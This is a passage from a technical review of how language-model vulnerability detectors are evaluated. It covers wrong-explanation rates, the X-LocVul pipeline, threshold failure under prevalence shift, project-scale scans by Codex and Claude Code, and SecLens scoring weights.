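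SBVUL's rule is also strict, because the answer that names line 11 scores zero even though it identifies the cause correctly. In each of SBVUL's configurations, between 30 and 84 confirmed statements had an acceptable explanation but the wrong line. Counting them as right would raise the precision of Opus at extra-high effort from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.43. Exact matching also requires the answer to name a line that exists. *X-LocVul* (2026), covered in a later section, examines systems that generate lines that are not in the source.

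If the judge names the copy again in the patched function, despite the new check, SBVUL's rule adds a false alarm and the F1 for the third answer falls from 1 to 0.67. The other two columns stay the same if the evaluator scores only the vulnerable version.

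## Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A judge can correctly flag a function as vulnerable but attribute the vulnerability to the wrong code. In one function, a call to "strncpy", which copies text, can read past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the function but attributed the vulnerability to "sprintf", a later call that writes formatted text, and described the use of "strncpy" as "good practice". A developer who trusted this explanation would probably change the "sprintf" call and leave the vulnerability in place.

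The example comes from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which found that 30.3% of the correct verdicts from ten other models came with a wrong explanation, though an accuracy score counts those verdicts as successes.

### What the 30.3% counts

The test used code from real projects with 114 known vulnerabilities, including a vulnerable and a patched version for each. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 (3B) and GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model judged every version twice, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of fault to look for. This produced 4,560 answers, each with a verdict and a root cause.

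GPT-5 wrote the reference explanations from the vulnerability records, the fixes and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the 114, two researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's version, and their conclusions matched it every time. The evidence for the other 14 was unclear or conflicting, so people settled those. GPT-5 then compared each model's root cause with the reference. It rejected explanations that gave a different cause or location, left out an essential step or were too general. An explanation with mistakes elsewhere could still pass if its root cause was right.

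GPT-5 rejected the explanations for 725 of the 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of fault. Grok 4's rate with the basic prompt was 30.5%, so the wrong explanations did not come only from small models.

These figures combine correct flags with correct passes, and the rate for flags alone may be much higher. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 (8B) flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but identified the cause in fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct flags had a wrong explanation.

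Lu and colleagues also sorted the rejected explanations into 12 types of error. Two common types were ignoring code that rules out the supposed fault, such as an existing check, and misreading the logic within a single function. Invented variables and calls were less common. The explanations were also sensitive to superficial changes to the code, such as renaming variables and adding unused code. In 100 small artificial programs, these changes cut the models' average reasoning F1 from 53% to 27% with the basic prompt. This score credits a flag on vulnerable code only if the stated cause is right.

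### Accuracy when the cause must be right

If a share w of a judge's correct verdicts has the wrong cause, then

accuracy with the right cause = accuracy × (1 − w)

If a judge gave 80 correct verdicts in 100, about 56 of them (80 × 0.697) would also be right about the cause. The other 24 would count towards its accuracy but could send a developer to the wrong code.

The 30.3% is specific to this study, though, and the 56 is only an illustration. The ten models gave the right verdict in only 52.5% of their answers, and both the right verdict and the right cause in 36.6%. Models that close to guessing get many verdicts right by luck, with explanations unrelated to the real fault. A judge with 80% accuracy should have fewer lucky verdicts, and so a smaller share of correct verdicts with wrong explanations.

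Other tests give very different rates. In SecVulEval, 63% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct flags (57 of 90) had a wrong statement or reason. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, had two security experts read newer models' explanations for 64 vulnerable-patched pairs. All the vulnerable versions had a use-after-free fault, in which a program uses memory it has already released. GPT-5.5 judged about 60% of the functions correctly. It flagged about 69% of the vulnerable ones, a figure calculated from its published rates, but named the right type of fault in only 16%. Naming the wrong type is a less serious error than giving the wrong cause, as Jin and Chen's digit-counting example showed.

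Hu and colleagues say in their abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their audit table contains no such figure. The closest figure is 61%, the share of Claude Sonnet 5's claims from outside knowledge that were wrong. Sonnet 5 made such claims in 44% of its answers, while the other three models hardly made any.

### Making each step cite its evidence

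In ordinary step-by-step prose, a model can state a conclusion that nothing before it supports. To address this, Lu and colleagues propose DAGVUL, which trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph. In this graph, each inference is linked to the earlier steps it relies on, and no chain of steps leads back to itself. The first steps may contain only facts found in the code. Later steps are inferences from those facts, and the final steps are conclusions that either a vulnerability exists or a check makes the code safe. For the packet example in the previous section, the model might state in step 1 that the buffer holds 64 bytes and in step 2 that the sender controls "len". In step 3, it would cite both and conclude that the copy can overrun the buffer.

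The model first learns from 8,157 example graphs. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards graphs whose chains all reach a conclusion and whose conclusion matches the reference. The test used 114 functions from SVEN, half of them vulnerable. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Method | Right cause found, of 57 vulnerable | False alarms | Reasoning F1 |
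|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 31 | 27 | 53.9% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| DAGVUL | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

DAGVUL's advantage came from raising far fewer false alarms, but it found the right cause less often than the same model with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Lu and colleagues report an average gain in reasoning F1 of 13.3% over their baselines, but not how many of DAGVUL's correct verdicts had wrong explanations. We therefore don't know whether DAGVUL reduces the problem measured by the 30.3% figure.

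When the prompt named the type of fault, a DAGVUL model based on Llama 3.1 scored 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its best. Both found the right cause in 43 of the 57 vulnerable functions, but the DAGVUL model raised 9 false alarms and Claude raised 13. The Qwen version of DAGVUL scored 77.5% in this setting, but this figure is less reliable. Its published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent only if the calculation left out 38 of the 114 answers. The study excludes answers that have no usable conclusion. Counting the excluded answers on vulnerable functions as misses would lower the score to 66% or less.

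Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 78.5% and 81.4% with the basic prompt and none of this training. They could search the whole project for relevant code, although they may also have used stronger models.

### Code the model never saw

A single function often doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable, so access to the rest of the project matters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argue that tests without this information have made models look worse than they are. They distinguish wrong conclusions that were reasonable given the code the model saw from correct labels given for the wrong reason.

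They illustrate both with a function that joins pieces of a message. The vulnerable version stores the total length in a variable that overflows above 64 KB, so the program reserves too little memory. The patch uses a larger variable type.

GPT-4o flagged the patched version because "erealloc", the project's own function for reserving memory, might fail and return a null pointer. "erealloc" actually stops the program when it fails, but its definition was not in the code GPT-4o was given. A human reviewer with the same code couldn't have known how "erealloc" handles failure either, so the fault lies entirely with the test.

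GPT-4o, this time shown "erealloc", also flagged the vulnerable version because the input might be shorter than 12 bytes. The project assumes that it never is, but the prompt omitted this assumption. A test that checks only labels would score this answer as correct. The omission explains why the model raised a false issue, but overlooking the overflow was the model's own failure, since the variable and its type were in the function.

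Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. With the function alone, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. With the surrounding code and a new scoring method that also required the right cause, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67%. These results don't isolate the effect of the surrounding code, because the new prompts also marked the statements relevant to the vulnerability and gave its type. The researchers also told any model that flagged patched code for an unrelated fault to ignore that fault and try again, up to four times.

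Models made reasoning mistakes even when they were given the surrounding code. Li and colleagues examined 21 patched functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged and DeepSeek-V3 passed. DeepSeek-R1 identified the fix in 19 of them but judged it inadequate. In six of those, it first reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how many false alarms come from missing code. Its system, CREED, prompts a model to work out what the developer assumed and when that assumption fails. Liu and Böhme ran it on 50 recently disclosed vulnerable functions and read the first finding for each. Thirteen findings were false alarms. In ten, code outside the function prevented the problem, and in the other three the model overlooked something inside it.

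Missing code matters most for faults that a later step could prevent. Hu and colleagues found that six models flagged 75% of functions that failed to release a resource, but also 73% of correct ones. Code that the model cannot see may release the resource later.

Missing code probably explains less of the 30.3%, because Lu and colleagues supplied the functions that call the code under review and those it calls, along with type definitions and global variables. Some necessary information may still have been missing, as it was for the 12-byte assumption.

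### Who grades the explanations

Some explanations marked wrong may describe a different, real fault. When Liu and Böhme read CREED's first findings, 27 did not match the known vulnerability, but the two confirmed by hand that 14 of those described other vulnerabilities. A grader that compares each answer with a single reference cause, as GPT-5 did for Lu and colleagues, would reject all 27.

The grader can also misread an explanation. In all three studies that used a reference cause, a model graded the explanations and people checked a sample:

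| Study | Grader | Grader agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 379 of 400 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 91 of 99 |
| Liu and Böhme | GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 |

For the last of these, two doctoral students in security labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the grader's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50. The grader disagreed with them on two, both times rejecting an explanation that they accepted.

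The grader agreed with the students on 48 of 50 findings, but its true error rate could be as high as 14%, the upper end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The mix of findings is a bigger limitation. The five systems in the study produced 912 findings on the vulnerable functions, and only about 13% explained the known vulnerability. A random sample of 50 would contain about seven correct explanations, so a grader that rejected everything would agree with the students on about 43. The sample is therefore good evidence that the grader rejects most wrong explanations, but weak evidence of how often it rejects correct ones. If both disagreements were correct explanations that the grader rejected, it would have rejected two of perhaps seven, which is a high rate.

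Liu and Böhme checked much more thoroughly for findings that the grader had wrongly accepted. They reviewed every accepted finding and found only one mistake. Their scores for finding vulnerabilities are therefore unlikely to be too high, but they may be too low. The grader credited CREED with explaining 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities and wrongly rejected its explanations for two more.

Lu and colleagues sampled 200 acceptances and 200 rejections separately, so the 30.3% can be corrected. People disagreed with 9% of the rejections and 1.5% of the acceptances. If those rates hold for correct verdicts, about 65 of the 725 rejected explanations were right and about 25 of the 1,669 accepted ones were wrong. The corrected rate would then be 685 / 2,394, or 28.6%.

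The true rate could be lower still. The 9% applies to all 2,846 rejected explanations, including those that came with wrong verdicts. A model that finds the right cause will usually give the right verdict, so most of the 256 mistaken rejections probably came with correct verdicts. If all of them did, the rate would be about 21%, and the judge with 80 correct verdicts would have the right cause for about 63 of them instead of 56.

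When people check a grader, the result also applies only to the prompt the grader was given. Hu and colleagues had three models grade the same explanations with two prompts, one asking for an overall judgement and one listing eight types of error. Depending on the model, the two prompts gave different results for 57% to 76% of the explanations.

The overall prompt also seemed to miss most errors. It found nothing wrong in 86.8% of the cases where a rule-based program detected an error. But the program read structured records of the reasoning, which the tested models had produced separately from the prose that the graders read, so some of the errors may have been only in the records. The program also counted omitted operations as errors, whether or not they affected the verdict. It found errors about as often in the reasoning for correct verdicts as in the reasoning for incorrect ones.

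## Detection, localisation and explanation in sequence: X-LocVul

Some security tools use one model to flag a function, a second to name the faulty line, and a third to explain the fault. An early mistake can lead the third model to confidently explain the wrong code. In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) tested what each model in such a pipeline contributes. Raters found unsupported claims in about 90% of the final explanations, and giving the explaining model the correct line and type of weakness barely lowered that share.

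### The three stages

The pipeline extends a two-model system that Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues presented in *LocVul* (2026). It works as follows:

1. A detector based on UniXCoder reads a function and estimates the probability that it is vulnerable. It also predicts the type of weakness. Only functions whose probability reaches a fixed threshold go on to the next stage.
2. CodeT5, another small model, writes out the statement it considers vulnerable. A matching step then replaces this text with the most similar line in the function.
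3. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small chat model, receives the function and the line, and sometimes the predicted weakness type. It writes an explanation with a root cause and a suggested repair.

The detector limits what the other two models can achieve. In the main test it flagged 4.7% of the vulnerable functions and 0.11% of the sound ones, so even perfect later stages would have explained fewer than one vulnerability in twenty. Its F1 was 7.7%. A logistic regression on the words in the code scored 10.2%, because it flagged 53% of the vulnerable functions, although it also flagged 17% of the sound ones.

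Kalouptsoglou and colleagues reported an F1 of 91.0% for a CodeBERT detector, but CodeBERT scored 4.1% in Le and Huynh's test. The earlier figure comes from a shuffled split of BigVul, while Le and Huynh removed duplicates and trained only on code older than the test code. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in a widely used BigVul split were exact copies of training functions. In their tests, StarCoder2's F1 fell from 68.3% on BigVul to 3.1% on PrimeVul, which has better labels and no such copies.

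Le and Huynh trained the detector on weakness types as well as on vulnerability, to see whether learning the types would improve detection. As a control, they trained another version with the types shuffled among the functions. This version had an F1 of 8.2%, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.7% with the correct types, so the meaning of the types did not measurably improve detection.

### Lines that are not in the source

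CodeT5 generates text instead of choosing a line number, so it can produce a statement that the function doesn't contain. Of the statements it generated, 90.83% were not in the function, even after Kalouptsoglou and colleagues normalised the formatting. Such a statement may still be close to a real one. They give the example of a model writing "copyString(buffer, input);" where the source has "strcpy(buffer, input);".

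Le and Huynh compared two ways of finding the nearest real line. Fuzzy matching compares the spelling, and semantic matching compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each line's content. The Top-1 results, which count only the first line named, were:

| Method | Top-1 |
|---|---|
| Exact matching only | 41.60% |
| Original ranking, before matching | 83.06% |
| Semantic matching | 82.21% |
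| Fuzzy matching | 83.79% |

The study reports that exact matching succeeds on 41.60% of functions, but that only 9.17% of the generated statements match any line. These figures could both be right if CodeT5 generated at least 4.5 statements per function on average, because a function can succeed on its first statement while the rest match nothing. The study doesn't explain the difference.

Fuzzy matching guarantees that the answer is a line in the function, but not that it is the vulnerable one. Suppose a function contains these two copies, and only line 34 is vulnerable because nothing limits "body_len":

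```
21  memcpy(hdr, src, hdr_len);
34  memcpy(body, src, body_len);
```

If the model generates "memcpy(dst, src, len);", that string is seven single-character edits from line 21 and nine from line 34. Fuzzy matching picks line 21 only because its variable names are shorter. The explaining model then receives a real line of code, but isn't told that the choice was nearly a tie. Matching would also return a line even if the function had no vulnerability.

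The benefit of matching over the original ranking was also unclear. Fuzzy matching raised Top-1 by 0.73 points, with a 95% interval from −0.76 to 2.31. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues, however, found that semantic matching raised Top-10 accuracy from 80.6% to 82.8%, a small but statistically significant gain. Le and Huynh no longer have the code that produced their original ranking, so nobody can check how it scored statements that match no line.

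### What better evidence did for the explanations

To test the explaining model, Le and Huynh chose 50 vulnerable functions, five from each of ten families of weakness. The model explained each function four times, each time with different evidence. Two people rated the 200 explanations without being told which evidence the model had received, though they could often guess it from the text.

| Evidence given | Root cause (1–5) | Support from the code (1–5) | Weakness type (1–5) | Repair (1–5) | Contains unsupported claims |
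|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line, predicted type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| Function, correct line, correct type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

The predicted line raised the explanations' score for support from the code by 1.15 points, and the gain remained significant after correction for the study's 15 comparisons. But their score for the root cause stayed near the bottom of the scale. This could mislead a developer, because the explanations referred to the code more convincingly but were no better at identifying the cause.

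Adding the predicted weakness type didn't significantly improve any score, probably because the predictions were too poor. In a separate series of training runs, the detector's F1, averaged over the weakness types, never exceeded about 10%.

Correct evidence significantly improved the scores for support from the code and weakness type. The weakness-type gain is unsurprising, because the prompt contained the right type. The root-cause score rose by half a point, but not significantly after the statistical correction. The model received the correct line and type together, so the test can't show which helped.

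Even with the correct line and type, 87% of the explanations contained unsupported claims. Better localisation would therefore not have made this model's explanations reliable. The 87% figure depends partly on the raters' judgement of what counts as unsupported. They agreed on 88.5% of the explanations, but would have agreed on about 79% by chance because such claims were so common. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45.

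The explaining model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about larger ones. It generated one explanation per function and condition, using random sampling, and the study doesn't measure how much a second attempt would differ. The test left out functions for which any of the four conditions produced no output, so the difficult cases may be missing.

### A threshold that failed on later code

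Le and Huynh also tested five separately trained versions of the detector on later code, using a threshold they had chosen on earlier code. No version flagged a single vulnerable function. Accuracy was still 96.6%, because only 3.43% of the functions were vulnerable.

The detector's scores were still informative. Its AUROC for separating vulnerable functions from sound ones was 0.782. Its PR-AUC, the area under a plot of precision against recall, was 0.110. A random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.034, the same as the prevalence of vulnerable functions.

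Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they can stay the same while every score falls below the threshold. These invented scores show how, with a threshold of 0.5:

| | Vulnerable functions | Sound functions | ROC-AUC | Vulnerable functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier code | 0.90, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 2 of 2 |
| Later code | 0.45, 0.22 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.80 | 0 of 2 |

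Each row has ten pairs of one vulnerable and one sound function. The vulnerable function scores higher in eight of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.80 in both rows. A threshold of 0.2 on the later code would again catch both vulnerable functions, with the same two false alarms.

The drop to zero was smaller than it sounds, because the detector had caught only 4.7% of vulnerable functions in the main test. Its threshold was already very strict. Its ranking also got somewhat worse, with PR-AUC falling from 0.146 to 0.110, so the threshold may not be the only cause. Le and Huynh can't calculate what a lower threshold would have caught because they did not keep the individual scores. They add that choosing a threshold from the test results would have made the detector look better than it is.

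A test on BigVul projects that the detector had not seen in training shows more clearly how an unsuitable threshold can make a detector miss vulnerable functions. The detector ranked functions fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.85, but caught only 0.2% of the vulnerable ones. The logistic regression caught 32% of them despite a lower ROC-AUC of 0.64.

The same problem occurs in network security. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports detectors that kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 on later traffic but caught only 8% of attacks at their old thresholds.

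Later code can also be harder for tools that have no learned threshold, such as the static analyser CodeQL. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran CodeQL's 2024 release on C and C++ code from different years, matching the projects and the numbers of vulnerable and fixed cases. F1 was lower on the later code whatever the gap between years, by 0.03 for a one-year gap and 0.16 for a nine-year gap. Some of this code is older than the release, so the decline doesn't come only from rules going out of date.

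### Correcting a probability for prevalence

A probability can also become wrong when the share of vulnerable code changes. Suppose a detector is calibrated on 500 vulnerable and 500 sound functions, and it gives 100 of them a 0.9 probability of being vulnerable. Of those 100, 90 are vulnerable and 10 are sound, so 18% of the vulnerable functions and 2% of the sound ones received a score of 0.9.

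Now suppose the detector reads 1,000 functions from a project where 2% are vulnerable, and nothing else has changed. It will give 0.9 to 18% of the 20 vulnerable functions, or 3.6 on average, and to 2% of the 980 sound ones, or 19.6. The true probability behind a score of 0.9 is then

3.6 / (3.6 + 19.6) = 0.155

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general formula. For a probability p calibrated at prevalence π, the corrected probability at a new prevalence π′ is

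p′ = p·(π′/π) / [ p·(π′/π) + (1 − p)·(1 − π′)/(1 − π) ]

With p = 0.9, π = 0.5 and π′ = 0.02, this is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.196), which again gives 0.155. Like Platt scaling, the correction keeps the functions in the same order, but a function now needs an original score of 0.98 to have a corrected probability of 0.5. A team that corrects its scores but keeps a threshold of 0.5 will therefore flag far fewer functions.

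The formula assumes that vulnerable and sound functions each look the same as before and that only their proportions differ. If so, the uncorrected scores of vulnerable functions would not fall, and a fixed threshold would catch about the same share of them. A change in prevalence alone is therefore unlikely to explain why X-LocVul's detector caught nothing on later code. More likely, the vulnerable functions had changed in ways that lowered their scores.

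The new prevalence is often unknown, but Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled code. Their method starts with the old prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate settles. In a test with a neural network trained on balanced artificial data, the average estimate was 14.7% when the true prevalence was 10%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. An error of that size would still change a score of 0.9 to 0.61 instead of the correct 0.50.

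The correction also needs reasonably calibrated scores. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the estimated prevalence became less accurate as calibration worsened, although using it was still much better than no correction. When a chat model is the judge, a further difficulty is that nobody may know the original prevalence, which is the share of vulnerable code implicit in the model's stated probabilities. A team could instead recalibrate the scores on labelled code from the project, as described in the section "How confidence compares with tested code security and correctness". *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that the choice of recalibration method matters. In its tests on medical images, simple temperature scaling, which adjusts how extreme the probabilities are, was not enough after a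 change in prevalence.

### When the pipeline should abstain

Le and Huynh propose measuring a false-assurance rate, which concerns confident outputs whose evidence is incorrect or unsupported. They don't specify what to divide by. The most useful version for a developer would be

false-assurance rate = confident outputs with incorrect or unsupported evidence / all confident outputs

Dividing by all outputs would understate the problem, as it did with the False Trust rate. If X-LocVul had presented all its rated explanations as reliable, the rate, counting only unsupported claims, would have been at least 86% under every condition.

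To lower the rate, the pipeline would have to withhold doubtful explanations. Le and Huynh argue that a confidence threshold on its own isn't enough, and that the decision to abstain should take at least five things into account:

- whether the detector's probabilities are calibrated
- how far the best-matching line is ahead of the next one
- whether fuzzy and semantic matching choose the same line
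- how widely the detector's probabilities are spread over the weakness types
- whether the explanation is consistent with the line

In the example with two "memcpy" calls, the small difference between seven and nine edits would be a reason to abstain. Agreement between the two matching methods is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both start from the same generated statement. If that statement describes the wrong operation, both methods can pick the same wrong line.

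These conditions are untested, and each one could also remove correct findings. Le and Huynh therefore want evaluations to report how many cases remain after each check, along with risk-coverage curves for both detection and explanation. If three successive checks each kept 80% of the cases that reached them, about 51% would remain after all three. Le and Huynh also recommend that a team record the date, calibration data and expected prevalence when it chooses a threshold, so that it can tell when to recalibrate.

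### Why there is no end-to-end score

The pipeline succeeds on a vulnerable function only if all three stages do:

P(success) = P(flagged) × P(right line, if flagged) × P(right explanation, if flagged and right line)

Le and Huynh cannot calculate the share of vulnerable functions that X-LocVul both detects and localises correctly, because they tested the stages on different sets of functions. Multiplying the detector's 4.7% recall by the 83.8% Top-1 localisation accuracy gives 3.9%, but this assumes that faults are as easy to localise in the functions it flags as in the others. The flagged functions might well contain more obvious faults.

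The runtime test shows that combining results from different tests can be misleading. The detector takes about 3 milliseconds per function, while generating a line takes 283 and an explanation 503. On 100 vulnerable and 100 sound functions, the detector filtered out 95 sound ones and cut the average time by 47%. The other 105 functions went on to the later stages, so these must have included all 100 vulnerable ones. At the error rates from the main detection test, only about five of the 200 functions would have gone on, which would have saved about 97% of the time but missed 95 of the 100 vulnerabilities.

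Missing records make such differences hard to resolve. Le and Huynh no longer have the list of functions in the detection tests, the detector's individual predictions, the final prompt for the explanations or the raters' original instructions. The surviving sample counts for the main detection test conflict with its published accuracy figures, so the study omits the counts. Only the statistics on the 200 rated explanations can be recalculated from public files. For their next experiment, Le and Huynh recommend running one published set of functions through all three stages and counting every case where a stage produces no output.

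## False alarms and unknown misses when whole projects are scanned

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searched the multimedia project gpac for null-pointer faults and reported four. A later check accepted all four as real, so Codex's precision was 100%. The same check accepted 72 of 300 sampled warnings from the static analyser CodeQL. Codex therefore missed most of the faults, unless many of those 72 warnings describe the same few.

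*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven tools in this way: two general coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6), five specialised tools built around language models, and four static analysers that use no language model.

### Known vulnerabilities and new warnings

The first test used 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types in C, C++ and Java projects. For the second, Li and colleagues ran the tools on recent versions of 24 open-source projects or modules, including parts of Linux, Vim and Jenkins, and searched each one for a single type of fault. They sampled up to 300 warnings per tool and project, and Codex labelled each one as real or false.

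The table combines the results for both groups of languages. The specialised tools (IRIS, INFERROI and RepoAudit) used GPT-5.4. Their totals are smaller because they handle only some of the fault types.

| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found | Warnings on current projects | Sampled warnings labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 20% |
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 79% |
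| IRIS | 33 of 105 (31%) | 268 | 79% |
| INFERROI | 33 of 50 (66%) | 1,068 | 96% |
| RepoAudit | 2 of 110 (2%) | 453 | 95% |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 (14%) | 6,874 | 85% |

Claude Code found more of the known vulnerabilities, but by Codex's labels only 28 of its 131 new warnings were real, against 35 of Codex's 44. Claude Code cost less per warning ($1.77 against $2.93) but more than twice as much per real warning (about $8.30 against $3.70).

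Many of the misses arose because the tools did not recognise a project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. When Li and colleagues gave the tools a list of those functions, the share of known memory leaks found rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. The scores on known vulnerabilities may be too high, because the models could have seen public descriptions of those vulnerabilities in training. Li and colleagues found no sign of this in the agents' session records but could not rule it out.

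### Why the false alarms happened

Li and colleagues sorted the 5,896 false alarms by main cause:

| Main cause | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmless operation as relevant to a vulnerability | 3,734 | 63.3% |
| Missing context from other functions, files or modules | 861 | 14.6% |
| Overlooking a check, initialisation or release of memory | 543 | 9.2% |
| Following a path that the program's structure rules out | 401 | 6.8% |
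| Ignoring conditions or values that rule out a path | 247 | 4.2% |
| Other | 110 | 1.9% |

The first row's figure depends partly on how causes were assigned. Each false alarm got only the first cause that applied in a fixed order, and harmless operations came before missing context, so a warning with both problems counts only in the first row. One configuration, IRIS with the older GPT-4, also produced 1,640 of the 3,734. Without it, the first row's share falls to 52%. For Claude Code, harmless operations caused 42% of false alarms and missing context 19%.

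One of Claude Code's false alarms shows how missing context causes an error. It reported a memory leak in the Linux function "create_cache", where the following happens:

1. Another function, "zs_create_pool", passes "create_cache" a pointer to a structure called "pool".
2. "create_cache" reserves memory and stores its address in "pool".
3. "create_cache" can then fail and return without releasing that memory.
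4. If it fails, "zs_create_pool" jumps to its error-handling code and calls "zs_destroy_pool".
5. This leads to "destroy_cache", which releases the memory using the address in "pool".

Claude Code based its warning on step 3 and did not account for the release in steps 4 and 5. A judge that saw only "create_cache" could not have detected that release, but Claude Code had access to the whole project.

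Claude Code missed a memory leak in ImageMagick, an image-processing program. One function reserves memory at line 2770 and can return at line 2785 without releasing it. Claude Code considered this safe because line 2831 releases the memory, but the early return skips that line.

### How far to trust Codex's labels

People could not label every warning by hand. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on the 355 warnings from which they derived the causes, or at least 25 minutes per warning. At that rate, the 6,345 warnings that CodeQL raised on gpac alone would take over 2,600 hours.

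They therefore checked a sample of Codex's labels. The labels were correct about whether a warning was real in 94.36% of 621 cases, and about the main cause of a false alarm in 87.76% of 425 cases. Weighted to match the full set of warnings, the estimates rise to 98.16% and 92.52%.

The 98.16% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because few of the warnings were real. Only 546 of the 6,442 sampled warnings were labelled real, so calling every warning false would have agreed with 91.5% of the labels. The 1.84% error rate means about 120 errors, equal to about 2% of the number of false alarms but 22% of the number of real findings.

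Codex also graded its own warnings. The human check should reduce this problem, because it covered up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project. Codex never exceeded either limit, so all 44 of its warnings should have been checked. However, Li and colleagues report only one accuracy figure for all tools combined, so we don't know how often people disagreed with Codex about its own warnings.

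### Why a scan has no accuracy

Calculating accuracy requires a count of correct passes. In the earlier example, the judge gave a verdict on each of the 1,000 functions, so correct passes could be counted. A project scan returns only a list of warnings. The rest of the project could be divided into files, functions, lines or paths through the program, but none of these is a natural unit for counting passes.

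A scan's accuracy depends heavily on whether files, functions or lines are counted. Suppose a scan raises ten warnings, five of them false, and misses five faults. If these ten errors are all in different files, the accuracy is 95% over 200 files, 99.95% over 20,000 functions and 99.999% over a million lines. The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit, because it is the share of acceptable files, functions or lines that the scan wrongly flags.

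Precision avoids the problem because it needs only the reported findings:

precision = real findings reported / all findings reported

recall = real findings reported / all real faults in the project

People can calculate precision by checking the warnings, but this doesn't reveal the faults that were missed. Li and colleagues therefore measured recall on known vulnerabilities and the share of false warnings on current projects. Their recall figure may not hold for vulnerabilities that nobody had found yet.

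Combining the tools' findings gives a partial estimate of Codex's recall on gpac. If the 72 accepted CodeQL warnings describe 72 different faults, Codex found at most 4 of 72, or 6%. Its true recall would be even lower if both tools missed other faults.

### SecLens and the choice of weights

Since a tool can do well on false alarms and badly on misses, a single ranking requires a decision about how much each matters. SecLens makes that decision separately for five roles. Halder and colleagues define 35 measures, which they call dimensions, in seven categories: detection, coverage, reasoning, efficiency, tool use, risk and robustness. Each role selects 12 to 16 measures and divides 80 points among them. After rescaling every measure to between 0 and 1,

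score = 100 × Σ(weight × measure) / Σ(weight)

where both sums leave out measures with no data.

The roles are a chief information security officer, a head of AI, a security researcher, a head of engineering and an autonomous AI agent. The security officer gives 26 points to three versions of recall, two of which emphasise severe vulnerabilities, and 6 to precision. The head of engineering gives 5 points to recall, 12 to precision and 22 to cost, speed and the amount of text processed.

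These weights nearly reverse the ranking of some models. The table shows scores from the test that put the code in the prompt. The last two rows show calculated scores for programs that always give the same verdict, instantly, at no cost and in the required format.

| | Security officer | Head of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.3 (1st of 12) | 66.2 (10th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.2 (2nd) | 73.3 (5th) |
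| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 (11th) | 76.7 (2nd) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2 (12th) | 76.3 (3rd) |
| Flags everything | 72.0 | 82.3 |
| Passes everything | 25.3 | 67.7 |

A program that flags everything without reading it would rank above all 12 models on the head of engineering's score and second on the security officer's. The engineering score has 62 points available in this test because the two measures that require a location are left out. The program gets 38 points for being cheap, fast and free of format and operational errors. It gets another 5 for perfect recall, 6 for the 50% precision that flagging everything gives on a balanced test, and 2 for its F1 in the programming language where it does worst. Its total is 51 of 62, or 82.3 out of 100. Even if only 2% of the code were vulnerable, it would still score about 70.

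The weights therefore make preferences explicit but are not justified as a measure of a judge's usefulness. Halder and colleagues based them on job descriptions, industry frameworks and their own judgement, and they invite organisations to change them. They did not test whether teams did better with higher-scoring models. Requiring a minimum ability to distinguish vulnerable from patched code would at least exclude the two useless programs.

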